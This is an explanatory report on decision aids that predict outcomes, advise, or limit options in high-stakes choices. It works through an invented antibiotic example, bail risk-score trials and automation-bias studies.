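# Decision support that limits high-stakes choices instead of predicting outcomes

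## How predicting, advising and limiting choices differ

A decision aid is a tool that helps a person choose while leaving at least part of the choice to that person. Examples include a hospital's prescribing screen, the risk score a judge reads before a bail hearing, and the software that keeps an airline pilot's commands within safe limits. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) defines a decision support tool broadly, as any system that supports the process of deciding. The broad definition is useful because a tool can help with one part of that process and not the others. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) summarises the three phases into which the economist Herbert Simon divided the process. In the intelligence phase, a person recognises a problem and gathers information about it. In the design phase, they set criteria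 and find alternatives, and in the choice phase they pick one.

Most recent research on decision aids looks at forecasting and recommending. *Beyond End Predictions* (Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form, in which a person sees the output of a machine learning model, a program that has learned patterns from past data. The output may be a factor that matters to the decision, such as a risk score, or it may amount to a recommended decision, such as a course of treatment. An aid can also cut down the options and leave the person to choose among the rest. Miller's criteria for good decision support include help with judging which outcomes are most likely, as well as help with finding options and narrowing them to the feasible or realistic ones.

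### The three roles in notation

Write x for the case in front of the person and A for the set of options open before the aid does anything.

- In the predictive role, the aid returns p(x, a), the probability of some outcome if the person takes option a in case x. (Some predictors ignore the option and return only p(x), such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date.) The person then chooses from A.
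- In the advisory role, the aid returns g(x), a single member of A. The person can accept or reject it, so the choice is still from A.
- In the constraining role, the aid returns C(x), a subset of A. This is the option set, meaning the options that the person can still choose after the aid has acted. The person chooses from C(x).

Buçinca and colleagues count a model's output on whether a patient has a certain disease as a recommended decision, although it looks like a prediction. Which it is depends on A, the set of options. If the doctor's task is to name the disease, the diseases are the options and the model's output is advice about which to choose. If the task is to choose a treatment, the same output is a prediction relevant to that choice. Identifying an aid's role therefore requires knowing what the person has to decide, as well as what the aid outputs.

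### Five antibiotics

Take an invented case. A man of 58 comes into hospital with a bacterial chest infection. His record has one line about allergies, "penicillin", with no details. His doctor has five antibiotics to choose from, and a model has estimated two things about each: the chance that the treatment fails, and the chance of a severe allergic reaction. (The numbers are made up and have no clinical standing.)

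| Antibiotic | Treatment fails | Severe allergic reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin (a penicillin) | 4% | 3% |
| Ceftriaxone (a chemical relative of the penicillins) | 6% | 0.2% |
| Levofloxacin | 9% | 0.02% |
| Doxycycline | 12% | 0.01% |
| Azithromycin | 15% | 0.01% |

If the aid predicts outcomes, it shows the doctor the table. She still decides nearly everything, including how bad a severe reaction is compared with a failed treatment and whether to believe the allergy record.

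In the advisory role, the program shows the doctor only the name of the drug it recommends, ceftriaxone. To make that recommendation, someone had to weigh the two columns against each other. Suppose the designer counted one severe reaction as equal to ten failed treatments and told the program to pick the lowest total. Amoxicillin scores 4 + 10 × 3 = 34, ceftriaxone 8, levofloxacin 9.2, and the other two above 12. If the designer had counted a reaction as equal to a hundred failures, ceftriaxone would score 26 and levofloxacin 11, and the program would recommend levofloxacin instead. The doctor sees neither the estimates nor the weighting. She can mostly only accept or reject the recommendation, though all five drugs are still available.

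In the constraining role, the doctor sees four names, because the designer has set a ceiling of 1% on severe reactions and amoxicillin is above it:

C(x) = {a in A : p(x, a) ≤ 1%}, where p is the chance of a severe reaction.

The list is unranked, so she still has to compare the four drugs. She may consider information that no available model covers, such as what the man said about the last time he took one of them. If the designer lowers the ceiling to 0.1%, ceftriaxone is also excluded, leaving her with three drugs.

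All three aids run on the same model. A constraint can come directly from a prediction, as this one does, so the roles differ in what they leave the person to do, but not necessarily in how they work. Other constraints involve no prediction. For example, a rule that removes every penicillin whenever the allergy field contains the word "penicillin" would leave the same four drugs. Statistical methods can also build a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency.

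The designer of a constraint has less to decide than the designer of an adviser. Ruling out amoxicillin takes only a minimum standard, while recommending ceftriaxone requires the designer to decide how many treatment failures are as bad as one reaction, and sensible doctors could disagree about that by a factor of ten. But the 1% ceiling is also a value judgement, made in advance by someone who has never met the patient.

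### Where an error ends up

Now suppose the allergy record is wrong. The man had a rash during a viral illness at age six, a parent blamed the penicillin, and the allergy has stayed in his record. His true risk from amoxicillin is 0.02%, which makes it the best drug of the five.

The predictive aid shows the mistaken figure, 3%, next to amoxicillin. The doctor can ask about the rash, decide that the number is too high and prescribe amoxicillin anyway. The error affects the patient only if it changes the doctor's choice.

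The advisory aid's suggestion of ceftriaxone hides the mistake, because nothing on the screen connects the suggestion to a doubtful line in the record. She can still prescribe something else, but people tend to favour a machine's output over other evidence, which researchers call automation bias. If she accepts the suggestion, the patient gets a drug that fails 6% of the time instead of one that fails 4% of the time.

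The constraining aid removes amoxicillin from her options. If the limit is absolute, she cannot order it even if her questions convince her that the man has no allergy. Under the 1% ceiling, the failure rate rises by the same two percentage points. Under the 0.1% ceiling, her best remaining drug is levofloxacin, which has a 9% failure rate, more than double that of amoxicillin, the drug he should have had. In general, if C(x) excludes the best option, the person choosing cannot select it, however skilled they are.

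Suppose instead that the man is allergic but his record doesn't show it, so the model puts his risk from amoxicillin at 0.02%. The predictor displays that reassuring number. The adviser recommends amoxicillin, which now has the lowest score. The constraint removes nothing, so the doctor has the same five drugs to choose from as she would without any aid. She will catch the problem if she asks about allergies, but she may not ask if she takes the full list to mean that the computer has already checked.

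A constraint's two kinds of error have unequal effects. If it wrongly removes an option, a person can't choose that option even if they knew better, but if it wrongly keeps one, they can still use their own judgement to reject it, however good or poor that judgement is at the time.

### Strict and lenient, hard and soft

How much a wrong exclusion costs depends on how the system enforces it. A strict system forbids choices outside the option set. A lenient system only discourages them. It might put amoxicillin at the bottom of the list, or behind an extra click, and a determined doctor can get to it. (In a lenient system, then, the option set is what she can choose without going against the aid.)

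Strict and lenient describe how a system treats the whole set of options, while hard stop and soft stop describe what happens when someone tries a particular action. A hard stop blocks the action or requires a third party's approval. When the doctor orders amoxicillin, for example, the order does not go through until a pharmacist approves it. A soft stop warns her and lets her proceed, perhaps after she types a reason such as "took amoxicillin two years ago, no reaction".

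The approval route means the doctor can't choose amoxicillin alone but can still prescribe it if the pharmacist agrees. A wrong exclusion then leads to a delay and perhaps an argument, but doesn't rule out the drug. This only works if a pharmacist is on duty and willing to approve it. A stop also shows the doctor that there is a limit. If the screen simply leaves amoxicillin off the list, she may not notice that there was a limit to question.

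An override is a person's decision to proceed against an aid's warning, advice or limit. The doctor overrides a soft stop by clicking through it, and overrides advice by prescribing another drug. She cannot override a probability shown on its own, because it comes with no warning, advice or limit. If she prescribes amoxicillin when the screen shows a 3% risk, she may have ignored the number or decided that the risk was worth taking.

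These roles can overlap. A constraint that leaves only one option in effect makes the decision if it is strict, and amounts to advice if it is lenient. A strict constraint that leaves no options in effect forces the user to turn to someone else. Real systems also mix the roles. A single prescribing screen could grey out amoxicillin, put a star next to ceftriaxone and show a risk beside each of the other drugs.

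### Levels of automation

Engineers ranked ways of dividing work between people and computers well before hospitals had decision-support screens. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave no guidance on design, though they were never intended to.

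The original table ran to three pages, and most people read it in summary. In the version from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, the human does the whole task at level 1. At level 2 the computer helps the human with options, at level 3 it also suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action and the human chooses whether to perform it. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, prints a revised version in which the human asks the computer for options at level 2 and selects from them, the computer suggests options at level 3, and it proposes one at level 4.

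Neither of these summaries of the 1978 scale has a separate level for narrowing the options, though people sometimes credit the scale with one. Narrowing is at most implicit in the step where the computer supplies options, since choosing which options to list also determines which are left out.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents a later scale with a separate level for narrowing the options. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. The paper also distinguishes four functions that can be automated to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In this scheme, predicting outcomes is part of analysing information, while advising and limiting choices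 are part of selecting a decision. A hospital, for example, could automate almost all of the analysis but very little of the selection.

However, the scale is a poor guide to how much freedom the person keeps, because it doesn't distinguish strict systems from lenient ones. Level 4 ranks as more automated than level 3, which is fair as a measure of how much work the computer does. But a person can refuse a suggestion at level 4, whereas a strict system at level 3 permanently removes options.

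Some experimental evidence supports treating the generation of options and the choice among them as separate tasks. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied who did each in a laboratory control task. Performance was significantly worse when the human and the system generated options jointly than when either did it alone. When the system made the selection, operators had a lower workload and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. Generating options jointly differs from choosing from a list that a machine has shortened, so these results don't show whether limiting choices helps. They do suggest that a seemingly sensible way of dividing the work of producing the list can make the human and the system perform worse together.

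### What makes a choice high-stakes

Severe or irreversible harm is one of the two features of a choice that matter most for the design of a decision aid. If a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a drug, the doctor cannot try another one, and no one would let her learn the limits of her software by collecting such cases.

The other is feedback that comes late or never. Eigner and Händler describe the usual cycle of decisions made with an AI system: the environment supplies a case, the system suggests an action, the person decides, and the person learns from the environment's feedback when to trust the suggestions. In high-stakes work, this last step often fails. A severe reaction to amoxicillin usually appears quickly, but it may take days to see that a treatment is failing, and by then there are several possible causes. Sometimes the feedback never comes, as when a judge keeps a defendant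 in jail until trial and so can't find out whether he would have come to court if released.

Some jobs also give the person very little chance to practise. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes work in which automation has left operators with great responsibility but very little to do, even though a wrong decision can have extremely serious consequences. An operator who rarely intervenes has few chances to learn where the automation goes wrong.

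The right role for a decision aid depends on the time available as well as the stakes. Miller recommends tools that set out evidence for and against a person's own options, but only for medium- and high-stakes decisions in which a human is ultimately accountable and has time to explore. A doctor choosing an antibiotic can often take ten minutes to consider such evidence. A limit on the controls is more useful to a pilot close to a stall, because it can work within seconds and the pilot has no time to read a list of evidence.

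Missing feedback makes a limit more attractive, because a limit can protect a person who has had no chance to learn when the aid is wrong. It also makes a bad limit hard to detect. Suppose a hospital's system forbids amoxicillin for everyone whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The man with the childhood rash gets doxycycline and recovers, but his record stays the same, and the hospital never sees a patient like him take amoxicillin safely.

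## What a prediction leaves out of a decision

Designers of predictive aids usually take for granted that a better forecast will lead to a better choice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes this as the "implicit expectation" behind algorithmic advice. Written out, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The aid predicts the quantity that matters to the choice.
2. The choice does not change that quantity in ways the model leaves out.
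3. Past data show what would have happened under the options people did not take.
4. The person deciding uses the forecast well.

A model can pass the usual accuracy tests even if any of these is false. But for some decisions all four are close to true, and the argument is strong in those cases.

### The case for prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that economists had neglected a class of decisions in which a forecast is most of what the decision-maker lacks. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A ruler who is thinking of paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If a is the action, y the outcome and u(a, y) the value of the two together, a change in the action changes the value by two routes:

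du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂y)(∂y/∂a)

The term ∂u/∂a is the direct value of the action for a given outcome. It depends on y, since an umbrella is more useful in the rain, so a forecast of y helps. The other term includes ∂y/∂a, the effect of the action on the outcome, which is a causal question. For the umbrella, ∂y/∂a is zero and the forecast is enough, whereas the rain dance is useless unless ∂y/∂a is positive. The paper's medical example is hip and knee replacement in older patients. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so a patient who will soon die of something else endures the pain and gets little of the benefit. The surgeon needs a forecast of death from other causes, which the operation barely affects.

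Bail in New York City looks like another such problem. A judge there decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A person in jail can't skip a court date, so detention cuts that risk to roughly zero, and nobody needs a causal study to find this out. The risk if released is therefore also the benefit of detention. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases and simulated a policy of jailing the defendants it ranked as riskiest. With the same number of people in jail, the simulated policy cut crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. ("Crime" in these figures mainly means failure to appear in court, since New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. The simulated policy also reduced other offences, including violent ones.)

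These are large gains, but in the simulation the ranking replaces the judge's decision. The figures don't show what judges would do if they merely saw the ranking.

### The critique of predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential applications, and argued that the same objections apply to all eight. Even an accurate prediction may not point to a useful intervention, and the recorded outcome may differ from the one people care about, as arrests differ from crimes. Predictions may also be inaccurate, because people's lives may be hard to predict at all or because a model may be applied to a population unlike the one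 it was trained on. They also argue that technical fixes don't remove unequal performance between groups, that people will game the inputs, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the promised savings. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm.

Supporters of predictive formulas can reply that human decision-makers have most of the same faults. Judges also learn from arrests instead of crimes, and a defendant may find a judge's hunch harder to contest than a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas across some twenty studies, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. This is a good answer to anyone who compares a formula with an ideal judge, but a weaker one to the complaint that formulas predict the wrong thing, because a formula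 can predict arrests better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions.

Defenders can also argue that better design would meet several of the objections, for example by estimating the effect of each option instead of a single risk. Wang and colleagues doubt that redesign solves the problems so easily. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the burden of proof. The bail simulation tests whether an algorithm does better than the judges a city already has, while the critics want positive evidence before anyone uses one. Either way, the premises have to hold in the particular application.

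### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Suppose a doctor has one course of a drug and two patients. Without the drug, patient A has a 60% chance of a heart attack and patient B has a 20% chance. The drug cuts A's risk to 58% and B's to 5%. (The figures are invented.)

An aid that returns only p(x), the risk in case x, puts A first by a wide margin. What matters for the choice is how much the drug changes the risk:

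b(x) = p(x, no drug) − p(x, drug)

A doctor might have two patients and only enough of a drug to treat one. The drug would lower A's risk of a heart attack from 60% to 58%, a drop of 2 percentage points, and B's from 20% to 5%, a drop of 15. If A gets the drug, the expected number of heart attacks between them is 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78. If B gets it, the number is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Over a hundred such pairs, a doctor who treats the patient at higher risk would see on average 13 more heart attacks than one who treats the patient who benefits more. A more accurate risk model wouldn't help, since the forecasts of 60% and 20% are already exactly right.

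The two rankings can disagree even when the drug is plentiful. If its side effects are as bad as a three-percentage-point rise in the risk of a heart attack, patient A should not take it, even though A is at higher risk.

Ranking patients by risk works when a treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. If the drug cut every patient's risk by a quarter, A's risk would fall by 15 percentage points and B's by 5, so ranking them by risk or by benefit would give the same order. A doctor can learn whether the drug works this way by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones, but not from a model that only ranks patients by how ill they are likely to become.

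The outcome chosen for prediction can also be the wrong one. A score that predicts rearrest, for instance, partly predicts where the police patrol. Better data on rearrests would make the score more accurate without making it a better measure of crime. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) connects this problem to validity in social science, which is roughly whether a measure captures what its users think it captures. The paper offers questions based on validity for developers to discuss when deciding whether a predictive task is legitimate.

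### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less.

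1. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance.
2. The centre keeps radiotherapy for patients with a good predicted outcome, reasoning that for them the side effects are worth bearing.
3. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has therefore withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.
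4. Those patients now die sooner. The model had already placed them in the low-survival group, so its ranking looks better than ever.

Invented numbers can illustrate the last step. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

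| Policy | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (before the model) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours (after) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, but the AUC has gone up, so a hospital that monitored the model by its AUC would count the deployment as a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that if a treatment never makes survival worse and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC never falls after deployment. Whether the model did harm depends on what doctors did before. Some patients lose a useful treatment if doctors used to treat everyone, whereas some gain one if doctors used to treat no one.

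A model can also become less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody, and now give an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack. Those patients have fewer heart attacks, so their risk moves closer to that of other patients and the AUC falls. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

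Calibration, the match between predicted percentages and observed frequencies, doesn't show whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model loses its calibration because it still predicts 40% survival for patients who now survive 20% of the time. But a model that helps patients also loses its calibration, because they do better than predicted. The paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, doctors either haven't changed how they treat patients or have changed only treatments that make no difference.

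The proofs cover one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment, and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they show that the problem can arise but not how common it is. The pattern of use is realistic, though, since doctors have prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The best test, according to the paper, is to give the model to randomly selected care-givers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. The paper also recommends that developers predict the outcome under each treatment. Statisticians have begun to do the same for prediction sets, and *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) computes a separate set for each action.

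### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Predicting the outcome under each option requires data on each option, but a court has no data on how the defendants it jails would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Information that judges use but the data omits can badly mislead a model. For example, judges might release young defendants with long records only when a parent comes to court and promises to supervise them. If most of those released behave, and the court's database doesn't record whether a parent came, a model trained on these cases will rate all young defendants with long records as low risk, including those whose parents stayed at home.

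The 2018 bail study dealt with part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Say the lenient judges release 80 people in every 100 and the strict ones release 70. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judges' 80 to jail, and the researcher compares misconduct among the remaining 70 with misconduct among the strict judges' 70. Every outcome in this comparison is on record. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the lenient judges jailed. Both headline figures from the simulation involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they rest partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

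An experiment can get further. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomise whether a judge sees a risk score and never touch the decision itself. They count two kinds of error: unnecessary bail for someone who would have behaved if released without it, and release without bail for someone who then misbehaves. Unnecessary bail is invisible in any single case. But randomisation makes the share of people who would behave the same, on average, in both halves of the experiment. Each of those people gets either unnecessary bail or a correct release, so

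change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

and correct releases are visible. If judges correctly release 56 people in 100 without the score and 58 with it, the score has spared two people in 100 from unnecessary bail. No one needs to know whether the number fell from 19 to 17 or from 12 to 10. The method does assume that the score affects an arrestee only through the judge's decision.

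### The trial in Dane County

The experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest, a court commissioner (also called a "judge" in the research papers) chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money, and cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides were given the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity, and it flags an elevated risk of new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a non-binding recommendation. In this report's terms, the aid was both predictive and advisory.

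Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the interim data. Their counts give the following shares:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it somewhat more often, but they imposed cash bail about as often as before. The score changed which defendants were given cash bail more than how many were. It did not make the decisions significantly more accurate for any of the three outcomes.

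Following the formula without a judge would have imposed more unnecessary bail, and for new violent crime its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. The researchers also varied how bad one kind of error was relative to the other, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the evidence never favoured the formula over the judge. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information about each arrestee, was also harsher than the judge, but it is an old model by now and this result is a poor guide to what newer ones would do. The best policy the researchers found was to show the score only in extreme cases, and even this cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

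The paper presents its results as an illustration of its method, using interim data that cover around 40% of the trial's cases. Its definition of an error also judges commissioners on how well they predict risk rather than on the benefit of their decisions. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved without it, even if bail would have made no difference to that person.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), does look at what happened to people. It found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of all arrestees in the group with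 the score went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

The paper offers two tentative explanations. The score may have been a weak predictor in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The bail decision may also have had little effect on behavior. The paper estimates that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision and behave under another. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have prevented little misconduct, though it could still have helped commissioners identify people who didn't need bail.

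The estimate also helps reconcile the Dane County findings with the New York simulation. Jail physically prevents people from missing court, so their risk of doing so is a fair guide to the benefit of jailing them. Risk is a much weaker guide to what cash bail will achieve, because cash bail leaves many people free.

The county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report, it would print the assessment for eligible defendants in custody.

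### Risk scores in other courts

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly consistent. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment overnight, by comparing defendants from just before and just after the change. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months, so an evaluation that ended after six weeks would have made the change look successful. Violent crime before trial did not rise, but there was weak evidence that non-violent crime did.

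In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) tested the same instrument that Dane County used. They advised the county to limit its use of the failure-to-appear scores in decisions about services, to clarify its procedures for overrides, and to monitor their effect on decisions. The focus on the failure-to-appear scale is consistent with that scale's weak results in Dane County, although two counties are a small sample.

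Some places have reduced jailing through larger programmes that include a risk tool. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) studied reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, that ranged from community treatment to risk assessment. Results from such programmes can't show how much the risk tool contributed. Across the wider literature, Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

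The premise that people use forecasts well is doubtful in courts, though the evidence doesn't show that judges are entirely to blame. In the interim Dane County data, judges who overruled the formula were right often enough to outperform it, and following it more often would have led to more unnecessary bail.

### Starting from the decision instead of the model

Buçinca and colleagues think developers offer a final prediction because they have a dataset and a technique that produces one, and rarely start by finding out what the decision-maker finds hard. The researchers cite experiments in which people relied on such predictions inappropriately, and others in which people learned about the task from an aid's explanations only when it gave no prediction. They want designers to study the work first and then supply information that helps with the difficult step. Developers would also need to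 collect different data, because a dataset that links raw inputs to final answers contains nothing about the steps in between.

The paper is a short position paper with no experiment of its own, and it doesn't show that the alternative works better. Its argument is also weaker for decisions like whether to take an umbrella, where the forecast is the missing information.

A constraint is another way to avoid handing someone a final prediction, but it still depends on some of the same premises. In the antibiotic example, the 1% ceiling on severe allergic reactions uses an estimate for each drug, so it fits the choice better than a single risk score for the patient would. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 1%, and the doctor doesn't have to work out what to do with a number. But the ceiling still depends on choosing the right harm to limit and having data on patients who took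 each drug. If a court used the Dane County scores to forbid cash bail for anyone rated 1 or 2 for risk of missing court, it would no longer rely on commissioners to interpret the score, but its rule would still be based on a scale that barely separated the people who came to court from those who didn't.

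## Automation bias and over-reliance

An accurate aid helps only if people can tell when to trust it. Psychologists first studied mistakes in this judgement in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour a machine's output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't.

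They made commission errors, following the computer's wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They also made omission errors, missing problems because the computer did not flag them. A doctor makes a commission error if she gives amoxicillin to an allergic man because a program recommended it, and an omission error if she doesn't ask about allergies because no warning appeared.

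### How researchers measure reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

| | Person goes along with the aid | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (commission error) | Justified override, though the person's own answer may also be wrong |
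| Aid misses a problem and gives no warning | Over-reliance (omission error) | Person finds the problem unprompted |

The simplest measure of automation bias is how often people accept wrong advice, but this includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure from Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of health-care studies. It counts only "negative consultations", in which a person gives a correct answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. These are cases of counterfactual harm, meaning that the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the aid. The review found rates of 6% to 11% in various medical specialties.

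When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it. If I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight of advice is

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. The weight she gave the advice is then w = (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

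Researchers use this measure to study anchoring, the disproportionate influence of information that a person sees early on, such as a number on a screen. But a positive weight alone isn't evidence of bias. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best final answer is halfway between them. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, which would be too little in such a case.

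### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI's mistakes came from a real model, which the researchers trained on one set of breast cancer images and then used on images from other sets as well. It was highly accurate on only about half of them.

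With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. To count negative consultations, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38.

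The study's headline figure of 7% is the 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates. Many of those estimates involved no wrong advice or no correct first answer to abandon, so the chance that an expert with a correct answer gave it up when the AI was wrong must be higher than 7%. Although average error improved, harmful switches across the threshold outnumbered helpful ones.

There were 19 negative consultations under the time pressure of a countdown and 19 without it. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but the researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases. Experts also moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown, 54% of the way compared with 48%, on a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. This increase was statistically significant. Experts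 with more experience moved less.

The study design probably inflates the 7%, because every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group did the task twice without the AI. Pathologists find these percentages hard to judge by eye, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway. Ordinary inconsistency may therefore explain some of the 38 cases and some of the 29 corrections.

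### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People who use an aid can also fail to notice that they don't know enough to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions wrong almost every time.

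In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The pattern held when the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. Across the experiments in which mistakes carried no penalty, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2% right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average self-rated confidence when mistakes carried no penalty was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

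People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would have reached without it.

Other experiments paid participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. Among people who saw AI advice automatically, these payments raised the share of questions declined from 1% to 7% and the share answered correctly from 7% to 14%. People without AI declined 39% of questions under the same payments and answered 27% correctly, the same share as without payments. The payments seem to have made people more willing to reject the advice, but not enough to keep them from losing money. If every answer that was neither correct nor declined cost 10 cents, people with AI lost about 39 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost about 4 cents.

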